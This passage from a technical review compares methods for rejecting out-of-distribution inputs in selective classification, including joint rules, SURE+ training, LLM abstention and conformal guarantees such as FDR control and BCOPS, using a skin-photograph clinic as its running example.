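The mixture may also include a third part, inputs from listed classes under changed conditions, as when patients start using a new phone camera. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) considers this case. In its ImageNet experiments, these inputs make up half of the wild sample, and only a tenth is OOD.

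Methods that assume the wild sample has only two parts, ID and OOD, count anything more common there than in the ID sample as evidence of OOD inputs. If the photographs from the new camera look different enough, the estimated OOD share would be close to 60% instead of 10%, and the estimated $p_O$ would mostly describe photographs whose correct label is on the list. The rule would then reject many of these photographs, even if the classifier labels them accurately. Setting the threshold on the old ID data would hide the problem, because the ID acceptance rate measured there would still be 90%. Adding labelled photographs from the new camera to the ID sample would remove the part of the difference between the two samples that the camera causes.

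## How well do joint rules work in experiments?

Joint rules do much better than MSP if they learn the likelihood ratio from the same kinds of OOD input they will later be used on. If they use OOD scores computed from ID data alone, they usually gain little over MSP, and some do worse. The table describes the three studies that compare such rules most directly. ResNets are a common family of image networks, and DeiT-B and DINOv3 are newer transformer networks.

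| Study | ID data and network | OOD test data | OOD share in tests | Main measure (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) | CIFAR-100 with ResNet-56, ImageNet with ResNet-101 | house numbers, scenes, textures, faces and others | mostly 50% | area under the risk-coverage curve, with an accepted OOD input counting three times as much as a wrong label |
| Franc and colleagues (2024) | ImageNet with ResNet-50 | SSB-hard, NINCO, iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | no effect on the measure | AuSRT with $\alpha = 0.5$ |
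| Li and colleagues (2026) | CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, ImageNet with DeiT-B and DINOv3 | near-OOD and far-OOD sets from OpenOOD | depends on the dataset sizes | DS-AURC |

### A ratio learned from the right OOD data

Franc and colleagues gave the linear rule and SIRC the same two ingredients, the classifier's estimated risk and a likelihood ratio learned from a wild sample that was half OOD. On SSB-hard, whose images come from categories missing from ImageNet, the linear rule had an AuSRT of 6.37% and SIRC had 14.27%. The learned ratio alone had 14.25%, and MSP alone had about 17%. The table gives AuSRT in percent for all five OOD datasets:

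| Source of the ratio | Rule | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild sample, corrected sigmoid | linear | 6.37 | 7.44 | 4.16 | 4.38 | 6.48 |
| | SIRC | 14.27 | 12.67 | 8.02 | 10.50 | 9.75 |
| Wild sample, ordinary sigmoid | linear | 7.28 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 5.33 | 7.22 |
| | SIRC | 11.27 | 9.28 | 4.34 | 5.94 | 7.22 |
| Known OOD images, rule tuned on the test data | linear | 5.88 | 6.67 | 4.04 | 4.23 | 5.82 |
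| | SIRC | 6.59 | 6.61 | 4.78 | 7.45 | 6.21 |

The 14.27% makes SIRC look worse than it is, because SIRC did better with the ratio from the ordinary sigmoid and then beat the linear rule on iNaturalist. In the last two rows, the team tuned each rule's settings to the test data, which nobody can do in practice. With those settings, the gap on SSB-hard was 0.7 points and SIRC was slightly ahead on NINCO. With the standard settings and the same known OOD images, the gap on SSB-hard was 7.1 points.

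SIRC's curved boundary reduces its performance only slightly on most of these datasets, and most of its disadvantage on SSB-hard comes from its settings, which are chosen using ID data alone. The linear rule has a formula for its multiplier, which is a practical advantage when the estimated ratio is on the right scale.

The task was also easier because the team trained on up to half of the images in each OOD dataset and tested on the rest. The results therefore apply to a clinic whose wild sample contains the same unlisted diseases as the images it later receives. We can't use them to predict how the rule would handle unlisted diseases missing from that sample.

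### Scores that use only ID data

Without OOD data, a joint rule has to use an existing OOD score in place of the likelihood ratio. In 2024, Narasimhan and colleagues tried the two scores that Xia and Bouganis had used in SIRC: the sum of the features' absolute values (L1) and the feature residual. The linear rule treats either score as an estimate of $p_I/p_O$ and uses its inverse as $g$.

This worked well for some OOD data on CIFAR-100. With house numbers as the OOD images, the area under the risk-coverage curve was 0.307 for MSP, 0.258 for SIRC with the residual and 0.205 for the linear rule with the residual. With scenes from Places365, the three values were much closer, at 0.338, 0.333 and 0.324.

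The results on ImageNet were more mixed. These are five of the eight OOD datasets:

| OOD data | MSP | SIRC, L1 | Linear, L1 | SIRC, residual | Linear, residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.241 | 0.248 | 0.337 | 0.178 | 0.145 |
| Scenes (Places365) | 0.227 | 0.222 | 0.261 | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| Textures | 0.220 | 0.226 | 0.270 | 0.219 | 0.252 |
| OpenImage-O | 0.203 | 0.200 | 0.222 | 0.201 | 0.215 |
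| ImageNet-O | 0.325 | 0.313 | 0.333 | 0.327 | 0.378 |

The linear rule with the residual was the best method on five of the eight datasets and worse than MSP on the other three. The linear rule with L1 was worse than MSP on all eight, and also on all twelve OOD datasets in a second experiment, which used 200 of the ImageNet classes and a ResNet-50. In that experiment, even the residual version did worse than MSP on OOD images chosen to be close to the ID classes. Its area was 0.247, compared with 0.209 for MSP.

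A bad second score seems to harm the linear rule more than SIRC. With L1 as the second score, SIRC stayed within 0.012 of MSP on all eight ImageNet datasets, while the linear rule was up to 0.096 worse. SIRC's shape, unlike the linear rule's, protects the MSP ranking from a useless second score. Narasimhan and colleagues acknowledge that their rules often do worse than SIRC when both use the same inaccurate ratio.

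Franc and colleagues tested more of the usual OOD scores in 2024. The best SIRC combination beat the best linear one on the two harder datasets, with an AuSRT of 16.99% against 17.40% on SSB-hard and 12.96% against 13.37% on NINCO. The linear rule won on the three easier datasets, including iNaturalist, where it scored 6.76% against 7.70%. On SSB-hard, the quality of the ratio mattered far more than the choice of rule, since the learned ratio lowered the linear rule's AuSRT to 6.37%.

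### Why a later test found almost no gain

In March 2026, Li and colleagues tested the linear rule of Narasimhan and colleagues on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18. MSP had an area under the risk-coverage curve of 0.203 on near-OOD data and 0.368 on far-OOD data. The linear rule had the same values to three decimals with L1, and 0.199 and 0.357 with the residual. The residual version thus reduced the area on far-OOD data by 3%, compared with 33% in the 2024 experiment with house numbers. On ImageNet with DeiT-B, both versions were slightly worse than MSP.

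Much of this disagreement comes from the measure. Li and colleagues count an accepted OOD input as one error, the same as a wrong label, while the main results from 2024 count it three times as much. Narasimhan and colleagues also reported results for other weights. The table compares MSP with the linear rule that uses the residual:

| Weight of an accepted OOD input, relative to a wrong label | House numbers: MSP | Linear | Reduction | Scenes: MSP | Linear | Reduction |
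|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.256 | 0.232 | 9% | 0.271 | 0.271 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.307 | 0.205 | 33% | 0.338 | 0.324 | 4% |
| 9 | 0.336 | 0.187 | 44% | 0.376 | 0.347 | 8% |

With equal weights, the gain is 9% for house numbers and zero for scenes. These gains are fairly close to the 3% that Li and colleagues found for a far-OOD group that includes both. The second score is meant to catch OOD inputs, so it helps more when accepting them is a worse error.

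Narasimhan and colleagues also used the known OOD share to change the balance between the two scores as the rejection rate changed, while Li and colleagues treated the rule as a single fixed score. The two groups trained different networks too. We can't separate these effects, but the weights alone account for a large part of the difference in results.

The OOD share in the test set matters too. For house numbers, with the weight of 3, Narasimhan and colleagues found these areas:

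| OOD share in the test set | MSP | SIRC, residual | Linear, residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.063 | 0.062 | 0.062 |
| 25% | 0.166 | 0.133 | 0.110 |
| 50% | 0.307 | 0.258 | 0.205 |
| 75% | 0.488 | 0.442 | 0.378 |
| 99% | 0.731 | 0.726 | 0.719 |

The three methods perform almost equally when the OOD share is 1% or 99%. At 1%, nearly all the risk comes from wrong labels on ID inputs, which a better OOD score can't do much to reduce. At 99%, most of the accepted inputs are OOD whichever method is used. A clinic with a 1% share that read only the 50% row would expect a much larger benefit than it would get. The team gave the linear rule the true share for each row, so the table doesn't include the effect of misestimating it.

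### Two thresholds on near and far OOD data

Li and colleagues mainly wanted to compare systems that use one threshold with systems that use two. They kept MSP as the confidence score, paired it with each of 18 other scores as the OOD score, and searched for the best pair of thresholds. The table gives DS-AURC for MSP alone and for the best of the 18 pairs:

| ID data and network | OOD data | MSP alone | Best pair | Reduction |
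|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | near | 0.202 | 0.196 | 3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | far | 0.368 | 0.313 | 15% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-B | near | 0.241 | 0.226 | 6% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-B | far | 0.098 | 0.077 | 21% |

The second threshold helped much more on far-OOD data. The gains in DS-F1 were smaller. On CIFAR-100, the best pair raised DS-F1 from 67.4% to 67.7% on near-OOD data and from 57.0% to 59.2% on far-OOD data. On ImageNet, no pair raised it by more than 0.6 points.

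Even these figures are somewhat optimistic. DS-AURC uses the test labels to pick the thresholds, so adding a threshold cannot worsen the result, as Li and colleagues prove. Picking the best of 18 scores on the test data adds to the advantage. A 3% reduction could disappear once someone has to choose the score and thresholds in advance.

One far-OOD result shows why two scores can be useful. Gram, a score based on correlations between the network's features, had an area of 0.549 when used alone on CIFAR-100, much worse than MSP's 0.368. Paired with MSP, it gave the 0.313 in the table, the best result of all. A score can be poor at predicting which labels are right and still remove OOD inputs that the classifier labels with confidence.

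### Moving to new kinds of OOD input

In the 2024 CIFAR-100 experiments by Narasimhan and colleagues, a mismatched wild sample helped in some cases and did harm in others. The experiments also allow a direct comparison between rules that used a wild sample and a rule that used only ID data. In the "matched" column, the wild sample's OOD images came from the same dataset as the test images. In the last two columns, they came from general photograph collections.

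| OOD test data | MSP | Linear, residual (ID data only) | Learned, matched | Learned, Random Images | Learned, Open Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.307 | 0.205 | 0.221 | 0.289 | 0.315 |
| Scenes (Places365) | 0.338 | 0.324 | 0.199 | 0.305 | 0.182 |
| Resized scenes (LSUN) | 0.388 | 0.321 | 0.215 | 0.187 | 0.186 |
| Textures | 0.344 | 0.264 | 0.218 | 0.249 | 0.292 |

With matched data, the learned rule beat MSP by a wide margin on all four datasets. With Open Images in the wild sample, it was worse than MSP on house numbers and worse than the ID-only rule on textures. But on the resized scenes, both general collections worked even better than matched data, perhaps because those wild samples contained many more OOD examples.

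General photographs therefore seem to be useful training data for OOD inputs that resemble them. House numbers look quite different from most general photographs, and the residual score did best on house numbers without any OOD data. A clinic could compare both kinds of rule on whatever known OOD examples it has, but this would not show how each rule handles kinds of input that nobody has collected.

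Thresholds can also fail to transfer, even if the scores stay the same. Li and colleagues used CIFAR-100 as the ID data when they moved thresholds from CIFAR-10 photographs to MNIST digits. Their OOD score was ReAct, which limits unusually large features before computing a score. The table compares the pair of thresholds with each threshold alone and gives F1 in percent, where higher is better:

| Thresholds chosen on | MSP only | ReAct only | Both |
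|---|---|---|---|
| Validation data with CIFAR-10 | 24.4 | 24.9 | 26.0 |
| The test data with MNIST | 27.2 | 30.3 | 31.9 |

After the move from CIFAR-10 to the digits, two thresholds still did better than one by 1.1 points, but the move itself lowered performance by 5.9 points. The pair chosen with CIFAR-10 required an MSP of at least 0.927, while the best pair for the digits required only 0.371 and was also looser on ReAct. The stricter pair therefore rejected correctly labelled ID photographs that the looser pair would have accepted.

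Requiring a minimum ID acceptance rate would have avoided part of the problem, because that rate would have stayed the same when the digits replaced CIFAR-10. The OOD acceptance rate could still have changed.

### SURE+ and the quality of the classifier

Another way to improve the whole system is to train a better classifier and leave the selector alone. In the same 2026 paper, Li and colleagues introduced SURE+, a training recipe that simplifies an earlier one called SURE. SURE was designed to make a classifier's confidence a better guide to its errors on ID data. SURE+ has these parts:

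- RegMixup blends pairs of training images and trains the network to predict both labels in the same proportions. The network also trains on the original images.
- RegPixMix mixes each image with altered copies of itself or with images of textures, and keeps the original label.
- F-SAM, an optimization method, favours network weights for which small changes hardly increase the training loss.
- A running average of the weights replaces the final weights. One more pass through the training data then updates the network's normalization statistics.

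The training loss sums three ordinary classification losses, one each for the original, blended and mixed images. SURE+ drops SURE's special final layer and its loss that ranked images by how often the network got them right, because both added complexity for little benefit.

The table gives results on CIFAR-100 with MSP as the only score. Where there are two values, the first is for near-OOD data and the second for far-OOD data.

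| Training | Accuracy | AUROC for OOD detection | DS-F1 | DS-AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.3% | 80.8%, 79.3% | 67.4%, 57.0% | 0.202, 0.368 |
| SURE | 80.6% | 79.2%, 74.2% | 68.1%, 53.1% | 0.199, 0.393 |
| SURE+ | 81.7% | 82.1%, 83.0% | 70.7%, 61.4% | 0.173, 0.314 |

On near-OOD data, SURE+ lowered DS-AURC by 14%, while the best second score for the standard network lowered it by 3%. Most of SURE+'s improvement probably comes from better classification, since accuracy rose by 4.3 points and near-OOD AUROC by 1.2. A more accurate classifier can also be worse at OOD detection, as SURE's far-OOD AUROC was five points below that of standard training.

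Li and colleagues conclude that every part of SURE+ contributes, but in their step-by-step results, switching to F-SAM worsened far-OOD DS-AURC with MSP from 0.356 to 0.368. Adding RegPixMix then lowered it to 0.314, so this step accounts for nearly all the far-OOD gain over standard training.

SURE+ also helped when the team fine-tuned DINOv3 on ImageNet. Accuracy rose from 86.9% to 88.5%, and DS-AURC with MSP fell from 0.168 to 0.156 on near-OOD data and from 0.048 to 0.038 on far-OOD data. But PixMix, an older method that also mixes images, did better on near-OOD data, where its lowest DS-AURC with any second score was 0.140, compared with 0.145 for SURE+.

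A clinic could use SURE+ with any of the selectors discussed here, because SURE+ doesn't estimate the likelihood ratio or determine how to combine two scores. Combining SURE+ with a nearest-neighbour score gave the best far-OOD result on CIFAR-100, a DS-AURC of 0.253.

### Comparing correct and incorrect predictions

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, describe a different likelihood ratio, $p_c/p_w$, where $p_c$ is the distribution of inputs that the classifier labels correctly and $p_w$ is the distribution of all other inputs. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this ratio is the best score for separating the two groups. They argue that this approach is simpler than treating ID and OOD inputs separately.

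The OOD share is still part of this ratio. If every label on an OOD input counts as wrong, then in the notation used so far

$$\frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)} \;\propto\; \frac{1-r(x)}{r(x) + \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,g(x)}.$$

Accepting $x$ when the right-hand side exceeds a threshold $t$ is the same as accepting it when

$$r(x) + \frac{t}{1+t}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,g(x) < \frac{1}{1+t}.$$

This is the linear rule again, with a multiplier that depends on both the share and the threshold.

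Heng and Soh estimate the two distributions from labelled training data. One of their scores, Δ-KNN, compares an input's distance from correctly classified training examples with its distance from misclassified ones. Another, Δ-MDS, makes the same comparison using distances that account for how features vary together. These scores don't need the OOD share, but they also don't learn from OOD inputs. They work on OOD data only if those inputs are relatively closer to the misclassified training examples than correctly classified inputs are.

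Heng and Soh get their best results by adding one of these scores to a confidence score, usually the margin (the gap between the two highest raw class outputs). *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* had proposed the margin for this purpose in 2024. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve. CLIP is a network trained on images with captions, EVA is a large image classifier, and DistilBERT is a small language model.

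| Network | Test data | MSP | Margin | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | ImageNet and six altered or harder versions | 0.084 | 0.057 | 0.050 |
| EVA | ImageNet and three altered versions | 0.054 | 0.041 | 0.039 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet and three altered versions | 0.165 | 0.162 | 0.158 |
| CLIP | ImageNet with OOD images from four datasets | 0.116 | 0.097 | 0.083 |
| DistilBERT | Amazon reviews, including reviews from new users | 0.139 | 0.141 | 0.136 |

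The fourth row is the only one with OOD inputs in the sense used here. The altered versions of ImageNet include sketches and corrupted photographs, whose correct labels are on the list. For CLIP and EVA, using the margin alone gave most of the gain on these images. With a ResNet-50, all the gains were small, and MSP outperformed every combination on sketches.

*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* found a larger advantage for the margin among the inputs that the classifier is most confident about. It tested the EVA classifier on 50,000 ImageNet photographs and 17,256 OOD images from OpenImage-O, so about 26% of the inputs were OOD. Average risk over the whole risk-coverage curve was 0.126 for MSP and 0.117 for the margin. Over the lowest-coverage tenth of the curve, it was 0.131 for MSP and 0.010 for the margin. A strict MSP threshold didn't make this system safer, because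 some of the classifier's most confident predictions were wrong.

Heng and Soh's results for SIRC warrant some caution. On ordinary ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50, SIRC had an area of 0.189 and MSP had an area of 0.097. But SIRC's design should leave the ranking of ID inputs almost unchanged, and in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* its area on ImageNet was nearly identical to that of MSP. This discrepancy may come from the implementation or from how L1 behaved in that network.

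### Language models

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) studied a closely related problem in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. They trained a model on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, and tested it on mixtures of SQuAD and five other question sets. They also trained a second model, called a calibrator, to predict when the first would be wrong. At 80% accuracy on the questions it answered, the system answered 56% of all questions when it used the calibrator, compared with 48% when it used the first model's own probabilities.

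The calibrator learned partly from the first model's behaviour on unfamiliar questions, and this helped even when those questions came from a different source than the test questions. This result is more encouraging about transfer than the one for house numbers. However, the unfamiliar questions had right answers, so the system could gain by answering some of them, whereas a classifier has no correct label to give a photograph of an unlisted disease.

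The Amazon reviews in the last table are a more recent test on mixed text. The model predicts a review's star rating, and the test data combine reviews by familiar and new reviewers. The best combination improved only slightly on MSP, from 0.139 to 0.136, and the margin, which worked very well on images, did slightly worse than MSP. Even the reviews by new reviewers have a correct star rating, so the test doesn't measure how well a language system rejects text that fits none of its labels.

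Models that generate answers can also check them. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared self-checking with a score based on the average log-probability of the answer. For Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, self-checking reduced the error rate from 36.9% to 27.1% when the model answered 80% of the questions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, it reduced the rate only from 44.4% to 39.5%, and a simpler score based on the total log-probability reached 37.5%. These were separate tests, but they suggest that the best score for a mixed stream of questions would depend on the mix.

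Some language models learn during training when to abstain, which makes them harder to compare with systems that use a threshold. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that a trained model has one fixed coverage, while a threshold can produce a risk-coverage curve. The paper therefore adjusts the threshold until both systems answer the same fraction of questions, then compares their error rates. The result of such a comparison can still depend on the share of unfamiliar questions in the test set.

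*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) measures performance on familiar and unfamiliar prompts separately, which avoids that dependence. Its rule uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the rule itself determines when the model answers. The unfamiliar prompts have corrupted context, so the model should abstain on them. The paper sets every other method's threshold so that, where possible, the method answers as many familiar prompts as the rule does, then counts how many unfamiliar prompts each method answers. This is much like comparing OOD acceptance rates at a fixed ID acceptance rate.

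On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about passages, the rule answered between 3.6% and 7.6% of corrupted prompts. Semantic entropy, a score based on how much the meaning of a model's answers varies, answered most of them, but the comparison isn't quite fair because it couldn't be made strict enough to match the rule's coverage on clean prompts. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, every method except semantic entropy answered almost no corrupted prompts when the model also received a passage. But the rule answered almost no clean prompts there either, so its low OOD acceptance rate is weak evidence that it can tell corrupted prompts from clean ones.

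## What can be guaranteed without knowing the OOD share?

A clinic that doesn't know the OOD share can guarantee that its system rejects at most 5% of ID photographs, that at most 10% of the photographs it flags as OOD are really ID, or that its suggested labels include the right one for 95% of the photographs of each listed condition. These guarantees hold on average and for any score, even a useless one, so none of them limits how many OOD photographs the system accepts. The clinic needs labelled OOD photographs to limit that number too.

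### A limit on rejected ID inputs

Conformal calibration turns any OOD score into a threshold with a known ID rejection rate. For example, the system scores 999 ID photographs that were not used in training, giving stranger photographs higher scores. The threshold is the 950th smallest score, and the system rejects any new photograph that scores higher.

The proof assumes only that the 999 calibration photographs and a new ID photograph are exchangeable, which means that every order of the 1,000 is equally likely. Independent draws from $p_I$ meet this condition. If no scores are tied, the new photograph's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The system rejects the photograph only if that rank is one of the top 50, 951 or higher, so the probability of rejection is 5%. Ties can only lower this probability.

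This argument doesn't involve OOD inputs, so the limit holds at any OOD share but guarantees nothing about how many OOD inputs the system catches. If the score were a random number, the system would meet the limit by rejecting 5% of ID photographs, but it would also accept 95% of OOD ones. Real scores do better, but not reliably. Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *ASAT*, report that thresholds chosen to accept 95% of ID inputs also accepted between 32% and 91% of OOD inputs in OpenOOD's tests with CIFAR-10 as ID data.

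The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets, and a clinic has only one. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) use the known distribution of the true ID rejection rate across calibration sets, which is Beta(50, 950) in this example. Its standard deviation is 0.7 percentage points, and about 8% of calibration sets lead to a true rate above 6%. A more cautious clinic could use the 959th smallest score as its threshold, which would keep the true rate below 5% for about 92% of calibration sets.

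The guarantee fails if the ID photographs change after calibration, as when patients start using a new phone camera. Unnoticed OOD photographs in the calibration set are usually less harmful. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, proved a bound that explains why. Suppose 20 of the 999 calibration photographs are OOD. If they have the 20 highest scores, they raise the threshold, and the ID rejection rate falls to 3.1%. The limit still holds, but the system rejects fewer OOD inputs. If they have the 20 lowest scores instead, the ID rejection rate rises only to 5.1%.

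Deleting the strangest calibration photographs without checking them is riskier. If all 999 were ID and the clinic deleted the 20 highest-scoring, the ID rejection rate would rise to 6.9%. Bashari and colleagues recommend having a person label the highest-scoring photographs, perhaps 50, and removing only confirmed outliers.

### A limit on false alarms in a batch

When the OOD share was 1%, most of System A's rejections were mistakes, although it rejects only 5% of ID inputs. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected fraction of ID inputs among those a system flags as OOD, with the fraction set to zero if it flags none. The FDR depends on the OOD share, but a clinic can limit it without knowing that share.

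To do this, it first gives each new photograph a conformal p-value:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration scores at least as high}}{n+1},$$

where $n$ is the number of calibration photographs. Rejecting whenever $p \le 0.05$ would be the same as using the threshold above. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead chooses the cut-off from a whole batch. For $m$ photographs and a target FDR of $q$, it works as follows:

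1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the $k$-th smallest with the limit $qk/m$.
3. Find the largest $k$ for which the p-value is within its limit, and flag the photographs with the $k$ smallest p-values.

Here is a batch of ten with $q = 0.1$:

| $k$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.034 | 0.037 | 0.062 | 0.180 | 0.310 | 0.480 | 0.670 | 0.910 |
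| Limit | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The largest $k$ that works is 4, so the procedure flags four photographs. One has a p-value of 0.034, above its own limit of 0.03, but it is still flagged because the next p-value, 0.037, is within its limit. If the two smallest p-values had been 0.2 and 0.3 instead, the procedure would have flagged nothing, not even the photographs at 0.034 and 0.037.

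The batch provides the information we would otherwise get from the unknown share. An ID photograph has a p-value of at most $t$ with probability at most $t$, and the batch contains at most $m$ ID photographs, so we expect at most $mt$ of them to have p-values that low. If $k$ photographs in the batch have p-values of at most $t$, then $mt/k$ is a cautious estimate of the fraction of those $k$ that are ID. In the example, $t = 0.04$ gives $10 \times 0.04/4 = 0.1$, which equals the target.

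The estimate is cautious because it treats the whole batch as ID. Bates and colleagues proved that the FDR is at most $q$ times the ID fraction of the batch, so with a target of 10%, the FDR is at most 5% if half the batch is OOD. They also proved that Storey's correction, which estimates the ID fraction from the number of large p-values, keeps the FDR below $q$. Two of the ten p-values are above 0.5, so the estimated ID fraction is $(1+2)/(10 \times 0.5) = 0.6$, and the procedure runs with $q = 0.1/0.6$ and flags the fifth photograph as well.

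### The conditions and the cost

The p-values in a batch are not independent, because they all use the same calibration set. If the calibration scores happen to be low, every new photograph looks stranger. Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure remains valid under this dependence if the scores have a continuous distribution and the ID inputs in the batch are independent of each other and of the training and calibration data. *On min-Storey estimators for multiple testing and conformal novelty detection* (2026) assumes that, given the OOD scores, the calibration scores and the batch's ID scores are exchangeable. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) points out that the OOD inputs may each come from a different, arbitrary distribution.

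These conditions fail if one patient sends five photographs of the same rash, because the photographs' scores will tend to rise and fall together. Some other tests fail even when the photographs are independent. One is Fisher's test, which combines all the p-values to check whether a batch contains any OOD inputs. Bates and colleagues showed that a version meant to raise a false alarm 5% of the time raises one 20.5% of the time when a large batch has three times as many inputs as the calibration set.

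The FDR is an average, so it doesn't limit the fraction of false flags in any one batch. Among the four flagged photographs, that fraction can be 0 or 25%, but not 10%. If a batch contains no OOD photographs, every flag is false, so the guarantee means that the procedure flags nothing in at least 90% of such batches. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* gives upper bounds on the fraction of false flags in an individual batch.

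A low FDR can also mean that the system catches very few OOD inputs. In the example with four groups of photographs, 2% of ID inputs and 64% of OOD inputs are very unfamiliar. Suppose the score separates the groups but not the photographs within a group, and the batch has 10,000 photographs. Very unfamiliar ones then have p-values of about 0.02:

| | 1% OOD | 10% OOD | 50% OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
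| Very unfamiliar photographs | 262 | 820 | 3,300 |
| ID photographs among them | 198 | 180 | 100 |
| Estimated ID fraction, $10{,}000 \times 0.02/k$ | 76% | 24% | 6% |
| Flagged with a target FDR of 10% | none | none | all 3,300 |
| OOD acceptance rate | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.36 |

A fixed threshold that rejects this group would have an OOD acceptance rate of 0.36 at every share. At low shares, the procedure meets its guarantee by flagging nothing. This is reasonable if every flag leads to an expensive investigation, but not if the aim is to keep unlisted diseases away from the classifier, since every case of them gets through.

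Detecting rare OOD inputs also requires a large calibration set, because no p-value can be below $1/(n+1)$. Suppose 10 photographs in a batch of 1,000 are OOD and score higher than everything else. The limit for $k = 10$ is $0.1 \times 10/1{,}000 = 0.001$, so the procedure needs at least 999 calibration photographs to flag them.

If the mix of ID inputs changes in a known way, the clinic can give more weight to calibration photographs of the kinds that have become more common. Lim (2026) proved in *Almost Controlled* that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can then exceed its target FDR. In one example from a related selection problem, with 80 calibration points and a batch of eight, the FDR was 11.4% instead of 10%. The excess should usually be small. With 1,000 calibration points, a batch of ten and weights that differ by a factor of five, the worst cases that Lim found in an idealized model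 imply an FDR of at most about 11.2%. Lim also gives a lower target that restores the guarantee.

### One procedure to classify and reject

*Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems* (Guan and Tibshirani, 2019) introduces BCOPS, short for "balanced and conformal optimized prediction sets". BCOPS calibrates each label separately and returns a set of labels for each input. A set with one label is an ordinary classification, and a set with several means that the input could belong to any of those classes. If the set is empty, no listed label fits and the system rejects the input.

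BCOPS needs labelled training data and a batch of unlabelled deployment data, which may contain OOD inputs at any share. For the skin photographs, it would work as follows:

1. Split the labelled photographs into two halves, and do the same with the unlabelled ones.
2. For each listed condition, use the first halves to train a classifier that separates labelled photographs of that condition from unlabelled photographs.
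3. Apply these classifiers to the second halves. Include "eczema" in a photograph's set unless it looks less like eczema than about 95% of the held-out eczema photographs do.
4. Swap the halves and repeat, so that every unlabelled photograph gets a set.

Write $f_k$ for the density of condition $k$ and $f_{test}$ for the density of the unlabelled photographs. The classifier in step 2 estimates

$$v_k(x) = \frac{f_k(x)}{f_k(x) + f_{test}(x)}.$$

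If many deployment photographs show an unlisted disease, $f_{test}$ is high and every $f_k$ is low for photographs of that disease, so these photographs get low values for all the listed conditions. POSCOD gets much the same information from a wild sample, and in both cases the information is of little use when OOD inputs are rare.

The guarantee doesn't weaken in this way. For every listed condition, the set contains the right label with probability at least 95%:

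$$P_k\big(k \in C(x)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha, \qquad \alpha = 0.05.$$

The proof applies the earlier ranking argument to each condition separately. The guarantee therefore holds at any OOD share, even if the listed conditions become more or less common. A single threshold for all ID photographs does not protect against such changes, because its rejection rate can rise if a condition with high scores becomes more common.

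In 2019, Guan and Tibshirani tested BCOPS on records of network connections, where about 3.5% of the test data were kinds of attack missing from the training data. A random forest, a standard classifier, correctly labelled over 99.99% of the familiar connections but called more than half of the new attacks normal. BCOPS refused to label 97.3% of the new attacks and correctly labelled 99.94% of the familiar connections. On handwritten digits, where 6 to 9 were missing from the training data, BCOPS did better on the new digits than a similar method that doesn't use unlabelled data, but slightly worse on the familiar ones.

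An empty set doesn't prove that an input is OOD. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (2016) shows that empty sets can occur without outliers, because a set may leave out the right label for up to 5% of each class, and well-separated classes leave gaps between them.

The guarantee also doesn't limit errors among the photographs that get a single label. Suppose 1,000 eczema photographs produce 850 sets with both eczema and psoriasis, 100 with eczema alone and 50 with psoriasis alone. The right label is in 95% of the sets, but a third of the single labels are wrong. *Conformalized Large-Scale Selective Inference with Informative and Trustworthy Prediction Sets* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a milder example, with ordinary conformal sets for 30 images in three classes. Three sets missed the right class, an error rate of 10%. Leaving out the nine sets that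 listed all three classes raised the rate to 3 in 21, or 14%.

SCIP controls the error rate among the sets it reports. The same framework covers the false labelling rate, the expected fraction of OOD inputs among those that get a label. But the calibration and deployment data, including the OOD inputs, must be exchangeable. A clinic that wanted to limit this rate would therefore need labelled OOD photographs, in the same share as in deployment.

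With a limit of 5% and the cut-off that Guan and Tibshirani use, BCOPS can't exclude a label unless the half used for calibration contains at least 39 photographs of that condition. If even one listed condition is too rare to supply that many, its label appears in every set, so no set is empty and the system never rejects anything. The guarantee fails if photographs of a listed condition start to look different, because that changes $f_k$.

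Wang and Qiao (2022), in *Learning Acceptance Regions for Many Classes with Anomaly Detection*, developed a related method that handles the classes in parallel, which reduces the computation needed when there are many of them.

### Labels that appear later

Conformal Good–Turing classification treats unlisted diseases as rare members of the same population as the listed ones. In *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) assume that the data are exchangeable but that the sample doesn't yet include every label. Ordinary conformal sets, which are built from the known labels, then contain the right label too rarely. In one example, the next label has a 50% chance of being new, so these sets contain the right label at most half the time, even if their target is 90%.

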